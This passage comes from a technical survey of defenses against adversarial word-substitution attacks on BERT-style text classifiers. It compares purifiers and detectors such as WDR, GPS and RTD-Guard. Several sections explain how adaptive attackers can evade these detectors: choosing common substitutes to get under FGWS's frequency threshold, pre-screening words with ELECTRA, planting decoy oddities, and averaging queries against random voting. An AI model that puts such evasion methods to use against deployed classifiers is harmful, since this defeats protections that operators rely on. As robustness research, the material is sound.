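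On AG's News, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an ordinary BERT to 10.2% and that of an adversarially trained one to 54.7%. Adding DiffuseDef to the adversarially trained model raised its accuracy under attack to 84.5%, with 94.8% on ordinary texts. On IMDb, the three accuracies under attack were 7.7%, 44.2% and 82.1%. The attacks queried the defended system, so these are the strongest results here for a purifier whose scores are visible to the attacker. Some of the protection may still come from the random noise, which makes the scores fluctuate and the important words harder to find. Without averaging, accuracy on AG's News fell to 64.2%. Attacks that used access to the model's internals did more damage, and one reduced accuracy on IMDb to 28.2%.

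Short sentences are also difficult for this approach. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes a related method that removes dominant directions from the text's internal representation. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 6.3% to 30.4%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, point out that nobody has published an attack tailored to mask-and-refill, MaskPure or DiffuseDef, so their high scores come only from tests against general-purpose attacks.

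### When rewriting changes the evidence

A purifier can fail even without an attacker if it removes or reverses the words that justify the true label. In one example, the original news item reported that consumer prices had dropped because a rise in energy costs had reversed. After TextFooler altered the item, GPT-3.5 rewrote it to say that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier still labelled it "business" with 99.9% confidence, since the topic doesn't depend on which way energy costs moved. A classifier that sorted good news from bad might well have mislabelled it.

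Sentiment is easier to change by mistake. ExplainableGuard changed "hate" to "love" in a mostly warm film review that ended "except for that, I hate the movie", because the word contradicted the rest of the review. This counted as a success because an attack had altered the text. But people do write reviews that praise the actors and the photography and then say they hated the film, and a purifier that treats contradiction as evidence of an attack could reverse their verdict. Guan and colleagues report no accuracy on unattacked texts, so it is unclear how often this happens.

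LLAMOS, by contrast, kept the "not" that an attacker had inserted into "it's a charming and often affecting journey", and GPT-3.5 labeled the sentence negative. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure, but the sentence is now negative, and a purifier that deleted the "not" would also have to delete it from genuine criticism.

Random masking has a similar problem. MaskPure leaves any given word visible in 70% of the copies, whether the word is original or the attacker's substitute. If the sentiment of a sentence depends on one word, the vote will preserve a misleading substitute about as reliably as it would have preserved the original. Longer texts usually have other words that can outweigh the substitute, which probably explains much of the gap between AG's News and SST-2 in the results for ATINTER and GenFighter.

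To change a text "so that it is classified as the correct label", as LLAMOS's prompt instructs, a language-model purifier must first decide what the correct label is. An operator could therefore ask the model for the label and drop the separate classifier. Neither Moraffah and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues include this option among their baselines, so it is hard to say what the rewriting adds. The operator would still need a defense, though. When GPT-3.5 classified SST-2 sentences directly, PromptAttack fooled it 56% of the time.

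## Detectors that remove words and watch the classifier: WDR, GPS and RTD-Guard

WDR, GPS and RTD-Guard remove words from a text, as purifiers do, but they use the altered copy only as a test and don't replace the original with it. They compare the classifier's response with and without the words and flag the text if the difference looks suspicious. Like Randomized Substitution and Vote, they rely on attacked texts being fragile. The wrong label of an attacked text may depend on a few substitutes, whereas an ordinary text usually has several words that support its label.

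### WDR: one deletion per word

WDR (word-level differential reaction) comes from *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* by Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues. It replaces each word w_i in turn with a token meaning "unknown" and records how far the original prediction y still leads the best other label, using the classifier's raw scores z:

WDR_i = z(X without w_i)_y − max z(X without w_i)_y′ over all y′ ≠ y

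A negative value means that removing this one word changed the label. In the published example, a negative review calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier then labeled the review positive.

| Removed from the original | Lead of "negative" | Removed from the attacked text | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
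| nothing | 6.89 | nothing | 4.02 |
| worst | 3.43 | tough | −3.64 |
| sick | 6.76 | silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | realized | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute restores the negative label, even though the classifier had labeled the attacked text with 98% confidence (a lead of 4.02 between the two labels). The attack also made the classifier more sensitive to words that the attack hadn't changed. Removing "absolutely" reduces the lead by 3.23 points in the attacked text and by 0.03 in the original.

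The two substitutes seem to depend on each other. The whole attack moved the balance between the labels by 10.91 points, but removing "tough" alone moves it back by 7.66 and removing "silly" alone by 6.77, which add up to more than 10.91. This is only one review, so it is weak evidence that substitutes interact in general.

WDR sorts the values for a text by size, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and gives it to a second classifier trained to separate attacked texts from ordinary ones. Sorting discards the words and their positions, so the same detector can work on other topics and with other numbers of labels. Mosca and colleagues chose XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and trained it on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them attacked with PWWS. The classifier under attack was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Five other types of model came within two points of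 XGBoost's F1 of 92.4, so the choice made little difference. The first three values in the sorted list influenced XGBoost's decisions the most.

They then ran this detector on other data and attacks without retraining it. MR is the set of short film-review sentences on which DISP did badly.

| Dataset | Attack | F1: WDR / FGWS | Attacks caught: WDR / FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 / 89.5 | 94.2% / 82.7% |
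| IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 / 86.0 | 97.3% / 77.6% |
| IMDb | BAE | 88.0 / 65.6 | 96.3% / 50.2% |
| AG's News | PWWS | 93.1 / 89.5 | 96.1% / 84.6% |
| AG's News | BAE | 81.0 / 55.8 | 95.4% / 44.0% |
| MR | PWWS | 74.1 / 78.9 | 85.1% / 67.8% |
| MR | BAE | 68.5 / 29.4 | 82.2% / 18.5% |

FGWS had the higher F1 in only five of 28 comparisons, all of them with PWWS attacks.

WDR's detection rates overstate its performance, because it also raises many false alarms outside its training data. Against BAE on AG's News, it caught 95.4% of attacks with an F1 of 81.0, which implies that it flagged roughly a third of the ordinary texts. Against BAE on MR, it must have flagged about half. The label of a short sentence often depends on a single word, so removing that word can change the label even if nobody has tampered with the sentence.

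On IMDb reviews attacked with PWWS, the setting it was trained on, WDR caught 95.2% of attacks with a false positive rate of 10.5%. A lower threshold raised these to 98.4% and 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues suggest such a threshold for services where attacks are rare but missing one would be disastrous. But if one text in 100 is an attack, lowering the threshold reduces the share of flagged texts that are attacks from 8% to 5%, so it only makes sense where false alarms do almost no harm.

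The other drawback is the cost. WDR runs the classifier once for every word, or more than 200 times for a typical film review.

### GPS: how far the text's embedding moves

GPS (guided perturbation sensitivity), by Tuck and Verma, looks inside the classifier instead of at its output.

1. It averages the vectors in the classifier's last layer to get a single vector e(X) for the text.
2. It ranks the words by gradient, meaning how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the classifier's error, with its own prediction taken as correct. It keeps the top 20.
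3. It masks each of these words separately and measures how far the text's vector turns: s_k = 1 − cos(e(X), e(X without w_k)).
4. It lists two numbers for every word in the text, its importance and its shift s_k, with zeros for words outside the top 20. A small neural network, trained on labeled attacks, classifies the list as attacked or ordinary.

In Tuck and Verma's example, the attack changed "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" shifts the vector by 0.028, compared with 0.014 for "awful" in the original and 0.010 for "film".

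They also tried two rankings based on attention (the weights the network uses to combine information from different words) and a control that picked 20 words at random. The table gives the average shift over three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers.

| How GPS picks the words | Ordinary texts | Attacked texts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
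| Attention combined with gradients | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| At random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

The last row undercuts part of Tuck and Verma's explanation for GPS, which is that the attacker's words cause disproportionate shifts when masked. If TextFooler changes about 6% of a film review, 20 random words will include only one or two substitutes, which would have to shift the vector enormously to double the average. It is more likely that masking almost any word moves the vector further once the text has been attacked, just as removing "absolutely" did in the WDR example. This may be because the attack stopped close to the decision boundary, where small changes to the text can shift the classifier's output sharply. Tuck and Verma did not test attacks that continue past the boundary, so their results don't show whether this is the cause.

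Choosing carefully which words to mask still helps detection. Averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, GPS was 89% accurate when it chose words by gradient and 78% when it chose them at random. Some of that gap may come from losing the importance scores, because in the random condition every chosen word gets an importance of 1 and the scores no longer give the network any information.

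How much finding the altered words helps detection seems to depend on the dataset. On AG's News, the rankings that placed altered words higher also gave more accurate detection, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On Yelp the correlation was 0.72, and on IMDb it was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Two other detectors averaged 84% and 86% in the same tests. TextShield combines several gradient-based measures of importance, and the sharpness detector of Zheng and colleagues measures how much the classifier's error can rise when the word vectors change slightly. GPS has a higher average than both, but at least one of them beat it in each of the six tests with BERT-Attack, by 0.1 to 7.4 points.

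### GPS on attacks it was not trained on

The network in GPS's last step has to learn from labeled attacks, so GPS, like DISP, may do worse on attacks it wasn't trained on. This table gives the F1 for each pair of training and test attacks, on Yelp and IMDb combined.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 |
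| TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 |

A detector trained on TextFooler does about as well against BERT-Attack as one trained on BERT-Attack. Only the detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings does badly, scoring 0.649, slightly below the 0.667 it would get by flagging everything. Tuck and Verma attribute this to DeepWordBug being the weaker attack, but the sharpness detector, which uses a fixed threshold, scored 0.839 on BERT-Attack after the same change. The problem may therefore be the decision rule learned from misspellings rather than the signal.

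GPS transferred better between datasets. Its F1 fell from 0.883 to 0.878 when it was trained on Yelp and tested on IMDb, and from 0.902 to 0.855 when the datasets were swapped. To use GPS, an operator needs access to the classifier's gradients and a supply of attacked texts. The number of masked words matters little, as masking five gave over 98% of the performance of masking fifty.

### GradMask and RDE

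*GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) needs gradients but no attacked texts for training. It masks the few words with the largest gradients, usually one to three, all at once and uses the squared change in confidence as the score. Squaring doesn't alter the order of the drops, but it makes a rise in confidence count as suspicious too. This seems to matter a lot, since the area under the curve on IMDb was 95.5% with squaring and 71.2% without. Presumably, masking made the classifier more confident in the wrong label for many attacked texts.

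Moon and colleagues also tried masking every word in turn and using the largest change, which is close to what WDR does. The area dropped from 96.1% to 62.4% on IMDb and from 94.0% to 73.7% on AG's News, because almost any ordinary text had some word whose removal changed the confidence sharply. This is hard to reconcile with WDR's good results on the same datasets. WDR uses the whole list of values rather than only the largest, which may explain some of the difference. The test also used only 100 pairs of texts per dataset.

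RDE (robust density estimation), from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, detects attacks without removing words. It reduces the vector that the classifier computes for a text to 100 dimensions, then flags the text if the result is improbable under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to training texts with the same label. Before fitting, it sets aside outliers that would distort the distribution. On IMDb with BERT, its area under the curve was between 95.2% and 98.7% for four attacks.

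When attacks continued until the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label, RDE's area under the curve on IMDb fell by about 3 to 5 points. Yin and colleagues found a much larger effect at the usual 10% false positive rate. RDE's F1 against TextFooler fell from 72.8 to 45.0 on SST-2 and from 79.2 to 44.6 on Yelp. An attacked text that the classifier confidently assigns to the wrong class has a vector much like those of texts that belong there.

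### Why importance ranking can mislead the defender

WDR, GPS and GradMask all look for words that matter to the classifier's prediction, which resembles the first step of an attack. But the attacker ranks words by their effect on the true label, while the defender knows only the label that the attack produced.

The two rankings can differ. Suppose "great" adds 2.0 to the lead of "positive" in the restaurant review, and its replacement "tremendous" adds only 0.2. The swap cuts that lead by 1.8, which makes it valuable to the attacker. The defender receives the review labeled "negative" and masks "tremendous" to see how much the label depended on it. The lead of "negative" rises by 0.2, so the substitute appears harmless. This happens because the swap removed evidence for the right label without adding any for the wrong one. If "assumed" adds 1.5 to the lead of "negative", the defender will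 find that word instead.

Masking the most important words can also cause false alarms. In a genuine review, those words express the opinion, so masking them removes the evidence for a correct label. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GradMask's F1 fell as it masked more words, mainly because it flagged more ordinary texts.

The argument is sound, but its practical effect is smaller than it might seem. In Tuck and Verma's tests on Yelp, ranking words by gradient put more than 80% of the altered words in the top 20 when the attack had changed up to six words. Many substitutes evidently push the classifier toward the wrong label, as "tough" and "silly" did, and a defender can find those.

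### RTD-Guard: looking for words that don't belong

Zhu and colleagues' RTD-Guard avoids the ranking problem by searching for words that look out of place, regardless of their effect on the label. It uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model trained on replaced token detection. In this training, a generator hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator learns to tell whether each token is original or replaced. RTD-Guard uses the pretrained discriminator without modification, whereas DISP had to train its own on simulated attacks.

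For a text X, the detector works as follows.

1. ELECTRA computes the probability p_i that each token is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest p_i, which gives the text X^m.
3. It runs the classifier on both texts. With c as the label for X, the score is S = (f(X)_c − f(X^m)_c)².
4. It flags the text if S > 0.09, that is, if the confidence in c changes by more than 0.3.

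The detector always masks five tokens, even in an untouched text. In an ordinary news item, these are often rare names or fragments of garbled text. In one published example, two of the five masked tokens were punctuation around a garbled apostrophe. Masking such tokens rarely affects the topic, so the classifier's confidence should stay about the same.

Another example is a news item about a cyclist who won a gold medal in Athens. BERT labeled it "sports" with 99% confidence. TextFooler replaced 11 words, turning "women's road cycling individual time trial" into "females's routing bicycles capita time experiments", "Olympic Centre" into "Olimpia Clinics" and "Wednesday" into "Domingos". BERT then labeled it "science and technology" with 63% confidence.

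ELECTRA's five most suspicious tokens were "females", "capita", "experiments", "Clinics" and the first part of "Domingos". RTD-Guard masked them and left the other six substitutes in the text, among them "decorating" for "medal". The classifier was then 98% sure that the item was about sports, so at most 2% remained for science and technology:

S ≥ (0.63 − 0.02)² = 0.37

This is about four times the threshold, so RTD-Guard flags the item. The 98% isn't used in the calculation, because the score tracks the label the classifier gave the text as received.

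Masked text is no longer normal English, which *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) describes as a weakness of WDR and similar detectors. The classifier's reaction to unnatural text is less informative. That paper proposes masking words and refilling them with a language model, and the later version by Zhang and colleagues uses gradients to skip words that matter little. But refilling brought no benefit for RTD-Guard. On AG's News, the area under the curve for TextFooler attacks was 98.0% with refilled gaps and 98.4% with masks, and for BAE it was 96.7% and 97.8%. Deleting the tokens worked nearly as well. Once the right tokens are located, what replaces them seems to matter little.

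### The benchmark against seven detectors

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on the attacked texts published with RDE, including some made with TF-adj, a version of TextFooler that accepts only very close synonyms. The table gives the area under the curve, in percent, for attacks on BERT with AG's News, and the time each detector took to process 2,444 texts.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Time |
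|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability under GPT-2 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 123 s |
| Density without outlier removal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 41 s |
| FGWS | 84.2 | 91.0 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 78 s |
| RDE | 97.1 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 64 s |
| GradMask | 96.4 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 168 s |
| WDR | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 384 s |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 35 s |

The seventh baseline, VoteTRANS, appears only in the discussion of running time. Zhu and colleagues considered it too slow to run on all the data.

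The classifier alone needs 9 seconds for these texts. RTD-Guard runs it twice, which accounts for about half of its 35 seconds, and ELECTRA accounts for the rest. WDR takes eleven times as long as RTD-Guard, and the gap should widen on longer texts. Replacing the 335-million-parameter ELECTRA with a 14-million-parameter version cut RTD-Guard's total to 29 seconds but also lowered the area under the curve for BAE to 95.2%.

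The results for the other two datasets are similar.

| Dataset | Attack | FGWS | Best other detector | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 87.3 | 96.6 (RDE) | 98.3 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 90.8 | 95.6 (GradMask) | 98.0 |
| IMDb | BAE | 70.9 | 95.7 (WDR) | 98.1 |
| IMDb | TF-adj | 78.4 | 98.0 (RDE) | 96.5 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 87.6 | 97.9 (GradMask) | 98.5 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 91.0 | 97.3 (GradMask) | 98.6 |
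| Yelp | BAE | 70.3 | 97.4 (GradMask) | 98.3 |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 82.3 | 98.2 (GradMask) | 98.9 |

RTD-Guard leads in every setting except TF-adj on IMDb. Close synonyms in a long review are probably harder for ELECTRA to detect, although the same attack caused no such problem on Yelp. TF-adj also rarely succeeds. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, who built the collection, it worked against BERT on only 11% of IMDb reviews and 5% of news items.

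In all twelve settings, GradMask trails RTD-Guard by 0.6 to 3.8 points, a modest gap for a method that supposedly searches for the wrong thing. RTD-Guard's larger advantage is that it needs neither gradients nor attacked training texts.

### Why BAE defeats FGWS but not RTD-Guard

FGWS does far worse against BAE than against PWWS in all of these studies. On SST-2, Yoo and colleagues found that it caught 79.9% of PWWS attacks on BERT but only 34.7% of BAE attacks, at the same 10% false positive rate. BAE gets its substitutes from BERT, which tends to suggest common words, which FGWS doesn't replace. Even when FGWS does replace a substitute, the original word may not be among the candidates, because BERT's suggestions don't have to be synonyms.

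The same property probably makes BAE's substitutions easy for ELECTRA to detect. ELECTRA's generator produced the discriminator's training examples in much the same way that BAE replaces words, so the discriminator learned from many replacements like BAE's, although it was not trained to detect attacks.

### How far to trust the 97.8%

Results for BAE depend on which ordinary texts the attacked ones are compared with. On AG's News, BAE succeeds against BERT only about one time in eight, probably on texts BERT was already unsure about. Yoo and colleagues' main tests compare attacked texts with a separate sample of ordinary ones, most of which the classifier labels with great confidence. Moon and colleagues compare each attacked text with its own original, which is a harder test because the classifier may be unsure about the original too.

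In that harder test, GradMask's area for BAE on AG's News was 75.3%, compared with 94.5% in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. For TextFooler, which succeeds on most texts, the two results were close, at 95.6% and 96.4%. Other differences in setup may contribute to the gap for BAE, but RTD-Guard's 97.8% could well be lower on matched pairs.

The benchmark also omits the low-confidence check, which did well in Yin and colleagues' tests. At a false positive rate of 10% on AG's News, it caught 95.2% of TextFooler attacks and 96.0% of BAE attacks, compared with 97.5% and 98.1% for RTD-Guard in Zhu and colleagues' test. RDE's result for TextFooler is nearly identical in both studies, so the comparison is reasonable for this dataset. The confidence check would then achieve most of what RTD-Guard does on news items, with a single query and without ELECTRA. On Yelp, the check caught only 73.9% of TextFooler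 attacks, compared with 99.1% for RTD-Guard, but RDE's Yelp results also differ greatly between the two studies, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the detector.

If one text in 100 were an attack, only 9% of the texts RTD-Guard flags at a 10% false positive rate would be attacks. Zhu and colleagues report no detection rates at lower false positive rates.

The attacks in the benchmark were all static, and none took the discriminator into account. Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who can query the classifier but not the detector. ELECTRA's weights are public, however, so an attacker could run the same discriminator on every candidate word and discard those with a high replacement probability. This would leave fewer usable substitutes and might make many attacks fail. The attacker could instead leave five conspicuous but harmless oddities in the text for RTD-Guard to mask,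 which would use up its fixed limit of five masks without reducing the choice of substitutes.

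## When the attacker can query the defense

The most direct way to test a defense against an attacker who takes it into account is to attack the classifier and the defense together. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 for FGWS and their own defense, Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V). The attacks defeated FGWS on about half of the texts and barely affected RS&V.

### Five attacks on the whole system

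The test used a CNN classifier on AG's News and the same five attacks as the static test. Wang and colleagues left out DISP because running its extra models on every query would have taken too much computation. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system. In each defended column, the first figure is for texts built against the CNN alone, and the second is for texts built against the CNN and the defense together.

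| Attack | Undefended | FGWS: static → adaptive | RS&V: static → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% → 48.3% | 84.1% → 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% → 45.4% | 85.1% → 81.4% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% → 42.7% | 86.8% → 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 34.8% or 24.8% | 77.5% → 50.7% | 86.0% → 85.0% |
| Label-only | 41.9% | 80.0% → 50.9% | 88.1% → 89.4% |

The undefended figure for TextFooler is 24.8% in the static results and 34.8% in the adaptive results. The second figure is probably a misprint, because the average given with the static results, 36.8%, can be reproduced only with 24.8%.

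FGWS raised accuracy by 33 to 40 points against static versions of the other four attacks but by only 5 to 9 points against the adaptive versions, so it kept between a seventh and a quarter of its benefit. Against TextFooler it kept between a third and a half, depending on which figure for accuracy without the defense is right.

### How common words get past FGWS

FGWS replaces only words below a frequency threshold δ. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks got around it by choosing more common substitutes. An attack program can do this without any information about the threshold. If FGWS turns a rare substitute back into the original word, the substitution has no effect, and the program moves on to a candidate that works. FGWS also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text, so each query gives the program reliable information.

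Mozes and colleagues report, without giving figures, that attacks in their preliminary tests became much weaker when limited to substitutes as frequent as the original words. If avoiding rare words weakens attacks so much, it seems odd that FGWS offers so little protection.

The explanation is probably that a substitute can be far rarer than the original and still be above δ, so FGWS misses it. "Ancient", which FGWS missed in an earlier example, is about twenty times rarer than "old". In an invented example, suppose a common word has a log frequency of 8.0, and its ten synonyms have log frequencies of 7.9, 6.5, 6.0, 5.2, 4.8, 3.9, 3.1, 2.2, 1.0 and 0. With δ at 4.5, the attacker can use the first five without FGWS replacing them. If substitutes had to be roughly as frequent as the original, the attacker could use only the first.

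The adaptive test also shows that FGWS hinders the attacker somewhat. Attacks other than TextFooler changed 53 to 60% of the undefended CNN's correct answers, but only 44 to 53% with FGWS in place. So it can be true both that avoiding rare words makes an attack harder and that FGWS imposes only a mild version of that restriction.

An operator could raise δ to force attackers to use substitutes closer in frequency to the original words, but FGWS would then rewrite more words in ordinary texts. Mozes and colleagues chose δ using a static attack, and the best value against an adaptive one may well be higher. Retuning δ against an adaptive attack would be worth trying before giving up on FGWS.

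### Why random voting did so well

RS&V's results look much better, but under the label-only attack, its accuracy was higher in the adaptive test than in the static one. This shouldn't happen, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static text. The difference is only 1.3 points and could be due to chance, since RS&V makes new random copies each time. But the other four attacks gained only 0.8 to 3.7 points from access to the defense, which suggests that they made poor use of it.

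Wang and colleagues think the uncertainty in RS&V's outputs makes it harder for an attacker to find a good combination of substitutes. That is plausible, but such combinations could still be common even if they are hard to find.

An invented example shows how large this difficulty can be. Two candidate words lower the average confidence in the true label to 0.80 and 0.84, so the first is better for the attacker. RS&V's answers vary around those averages with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. If the attacker queries each candidate m times and averages the answers, the chance of preferring the wrong one is

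Φ(−d √m / (σ √2))

where d is the true difference between the candidates (0.04) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one query each, the attacker chooses wrongly 29% of the time. With ten each, this falls to about 4%. TextFooler may have to compare up to 50 candidates for a word, so a single lucky reading can easily put a useless one on top. Wang and colleagues don't report averaging over repeated queries.

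Noise can also help an attacker. If each vote has a 2% chance of being wrong, an attack that makes 300 queries will almost certainly see at least one wrong label. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the tester runs the finished text through RS&V again, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they did. If they counted the first wrong label, their scores understate RS&V's robustness, because the noise gave the attack many chances to succeed. If they ran a fresh vote, it would have reversed some apparent successes.

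RS&V also provides some protection that averaging wouldn't remove. On AG's News, it replaces 60% of the words in every copy but never replaces the most common ones. An uncommon substitute therefore survives in at most 40% of the copies, and two such substitutes survive together in roughly 16%. Even an attacker who knew the vote's exact average would have to find words that work despite this dilution. It is unclear how much of the 81 to 89% accuracy comes from dilution and how much from noise.

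### The 2021 benchmark under common limits

The benchmark by Li and colleagues gives some idea of the answer, because it includes three voting defenses and runs every attack on the defended classifier. Li and colleagues set four limits on the attacker:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a sentence-comparison model.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate replacements.
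- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words on AG's News and 10% on IMDb.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

They chose the second and third limits by loosening each until BERT's accuracy stopped falling much. The fourth is based on greedy attacks, which need about that many queries to try every candidate for every word once.

The table gives the main results with BERT as the classifier. SAFER, RanMASK and DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) average the scores of 100 copies of each text on AG's News and 16 on IMDb. The last column gives the average number of queries TextFooler made per IMDb text.

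| Defense | AG's News, ordinary | AG's News: TextFooler / BERT-Attack | IMDb: TextFooler / BERT-Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% / 27.2% | 10.3% / 5.8% | 488 |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 7.4% | 837 |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% / 32.7% | 19.4% / 11.0% | 646 |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% / 42.4% | 28.0% / 27.0% | 1,223 |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% / 39.3% | 39.5% / 38.5% | 1,702 |
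| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% / 49.5% | 22.0% / 36.0% | 1,493 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% / 41.8% | 45.3% / 39.9% | 1,026 |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, has the best result in three of the four attack columns. It is adversarial training applied to word vectors instead of words. At each training step, it repeatedly shifts the vectors to increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. An earlier version kept these shifts very small. Li and colleagues removed that limit and increased the number of shifts, and accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News rose from 31.6% to 51.5%. The classifier runs once per query and its answers contain no random noise, so noise can't have inflated FreeLB++'s score.

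None of these defenses comes close to RS&V's 85.0% under TextFooler. SAFER is the most similar, since it also replaces words with random synonyms and, in this test, combines raw scores, but it kept only 31.8%, or 46.6% when it shared the attacker's synonym list. The two tests used different classifiers with different undefended accuracies, so the results are not directly comparable. But SAFER averaged four times as many copies as RS&V, which should halve the noise. It is quite possible that RS&V would also do much worse if its answers were less noisy.

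SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6% when it counted labels instead of averaging scores. A nearly unanimous vote gave the attack almost no information, as in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

The limit on queries has a similar effect. The benchmark allows 2,200 queries for a 44-word news item. TextFooler used 583 on average against RanMASK, so it could have repeated each query fewer than four times within the limit. That limit is reasonable for a defense that always gives the same answer to the same input, but against a random one it can end the attack before the attacker has learned enough to choose good substitutions. The benchmark is no less useful for comparing defenses, but its figures for voting defenses are upper bounds on their accuracy under stronger attacks. It also doesn't cover DISP, FGWS, SEM or RS&V.

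### What a stronger test would include, and its cost

The usual rules for such tests come from research on images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that several defenses looked strong only because they interfered with the attacker's search. For randomized defenses, they attacked the average over the random choices instead of a single draw. They also treat it as a warning sign when an attack with more access does worse than one with less, as happened with RS&V and the label-only attack. Tramèr and colleagues' advice to tailor the attack to each defense also applies.

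In a test of RS&V along these lines, the attack should average repeated queries, with enough repeats that adding more no longer lowers RS&V's accuracy. The tester should classify every finished text many times with new random copies and report how often the answer is wrong. The static texts should count as part of the adaptive attack, so that the adaptive score can't exceed the static one. The test should also keep the limits on changed words and on similarity to the original, because an attacker without them can always change the label by changing the meaning.

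An attacker may want only a wrong label, or a wrong label that also avoids a flag. RS&V returns the label that wins the vote whether or not it flags the text, so either goal requires changing the vote. To avoid a flag, the attacker must also get the same wrong label from the text as submitted, before RS&V substitutes any words. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these goals, and the difference matters for a service that sends flagged texts to a person.

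Such a test is practical. In the benchmark, TextFooler made about 317 queries per news item against undefended BERT. Each query to RS&V runs the classifier 25 times on the copies and once on the original text, and only the 25 runs need repeating. In the RTD-Guard benchmark, BERT classified 2,444 news items in 9 seconds, or about 270 per second. The table combines these figures. Its first column gives the difference in confidence that the attacker can detect with a 4% chance of error, assuming a standard deviation of 0.05 as before.

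| Difference detected | Repeats per query | Classifier runs per text | Time for 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 1 | 8,200 | 51 minutes |
| 0.04 | 10 | 80,000 | 8 hours |
| 0.02 | 40 | 317,000 | 33 hours |
| 0.01 | 160 | 1,270,000 | 5 days |

A CNN would be faster, but a strong defense usually makes an attack run longer, so the actual running time could be several times longer. Even so, a research group could test 100 texts at ten or forty repeats on one machine. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to tell whether 85% accuracy has dropped to 50%.

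The number of queries needed is a bigger obstacle for someone attacking a real service. Altering one news item would take about 3,200 queries with ten repeats and nearly 13,000 with forty, which an operator could make impractical by limiting queries per user. Random voting may therefore be useful in a service even if a well-equipped tester can defeat it, but its value would then depend partly on the query limit.

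### Continuing until the text looks normal

An attacker who can't query a detector may still know what it looks for. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* tests such an attack against RDE, which flags a text if the vector the classifier computes for it is improbable for its label. The attack queries only the classifier, and keeps substituting words after the label becomes wrong until the classifier is 90% confident in the wrong label. These are the areas under the curve on IMDb, in percent.

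| Attack and classifier | RDE: static → continued | RDE after adjustment | FGWS: static → continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7 → 94.7 | 95.6 | 87.1 → 87.9 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6 → 92.9 | 94.5 | 88.0 → 90.5 |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2 → 92.4 | 94.2 | 90.8 → 92.2 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2 → 92.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 → 95.3 |

The continued attacks are harder for RDE to detect but slightly easier for FGWS, probably because they change more words and so introduce more rare ones. FGWS overtakes RDE against PWWS on RoBERTa. An attack adapted to one detector can thus be no harder, or even easier, for another to detect. Running both detectors might help, although an attacker could then adapt to both.

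The adjustment in the third column uses 80 attacked texts that the defender has already caught. A few training steps make the classifier less certain about these texts, which moves their vectors away from those of ordinary texts. RDE then recovers 28 to 64% of the detection performance it lost. All 80 texts came from static attacks, so the defender didn't need examples of the stronger attacks. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, going from 95.1% to 95.2%.

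The stronger attack did not need many more queries. With TextFooler and RoBERTa, it used 786 per text instead of 625. An even stronger version continued until the classifier was 99% confident in the wrong label. This was meant to approximate an attacker with full access to the model, who could work directly on the probability that RDE computes. The resulting texts evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors, were less probable under GPT-2 and were less similar to the originals. The paper concludes that human inspectors would notice such texts. Automatic measures support that, but nobody showed the texts to readers. The experiment also only approximates full access, and an attacker who worked directly on RDE's score might need fewer changes.

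### An attack trained to resemble ordinary text

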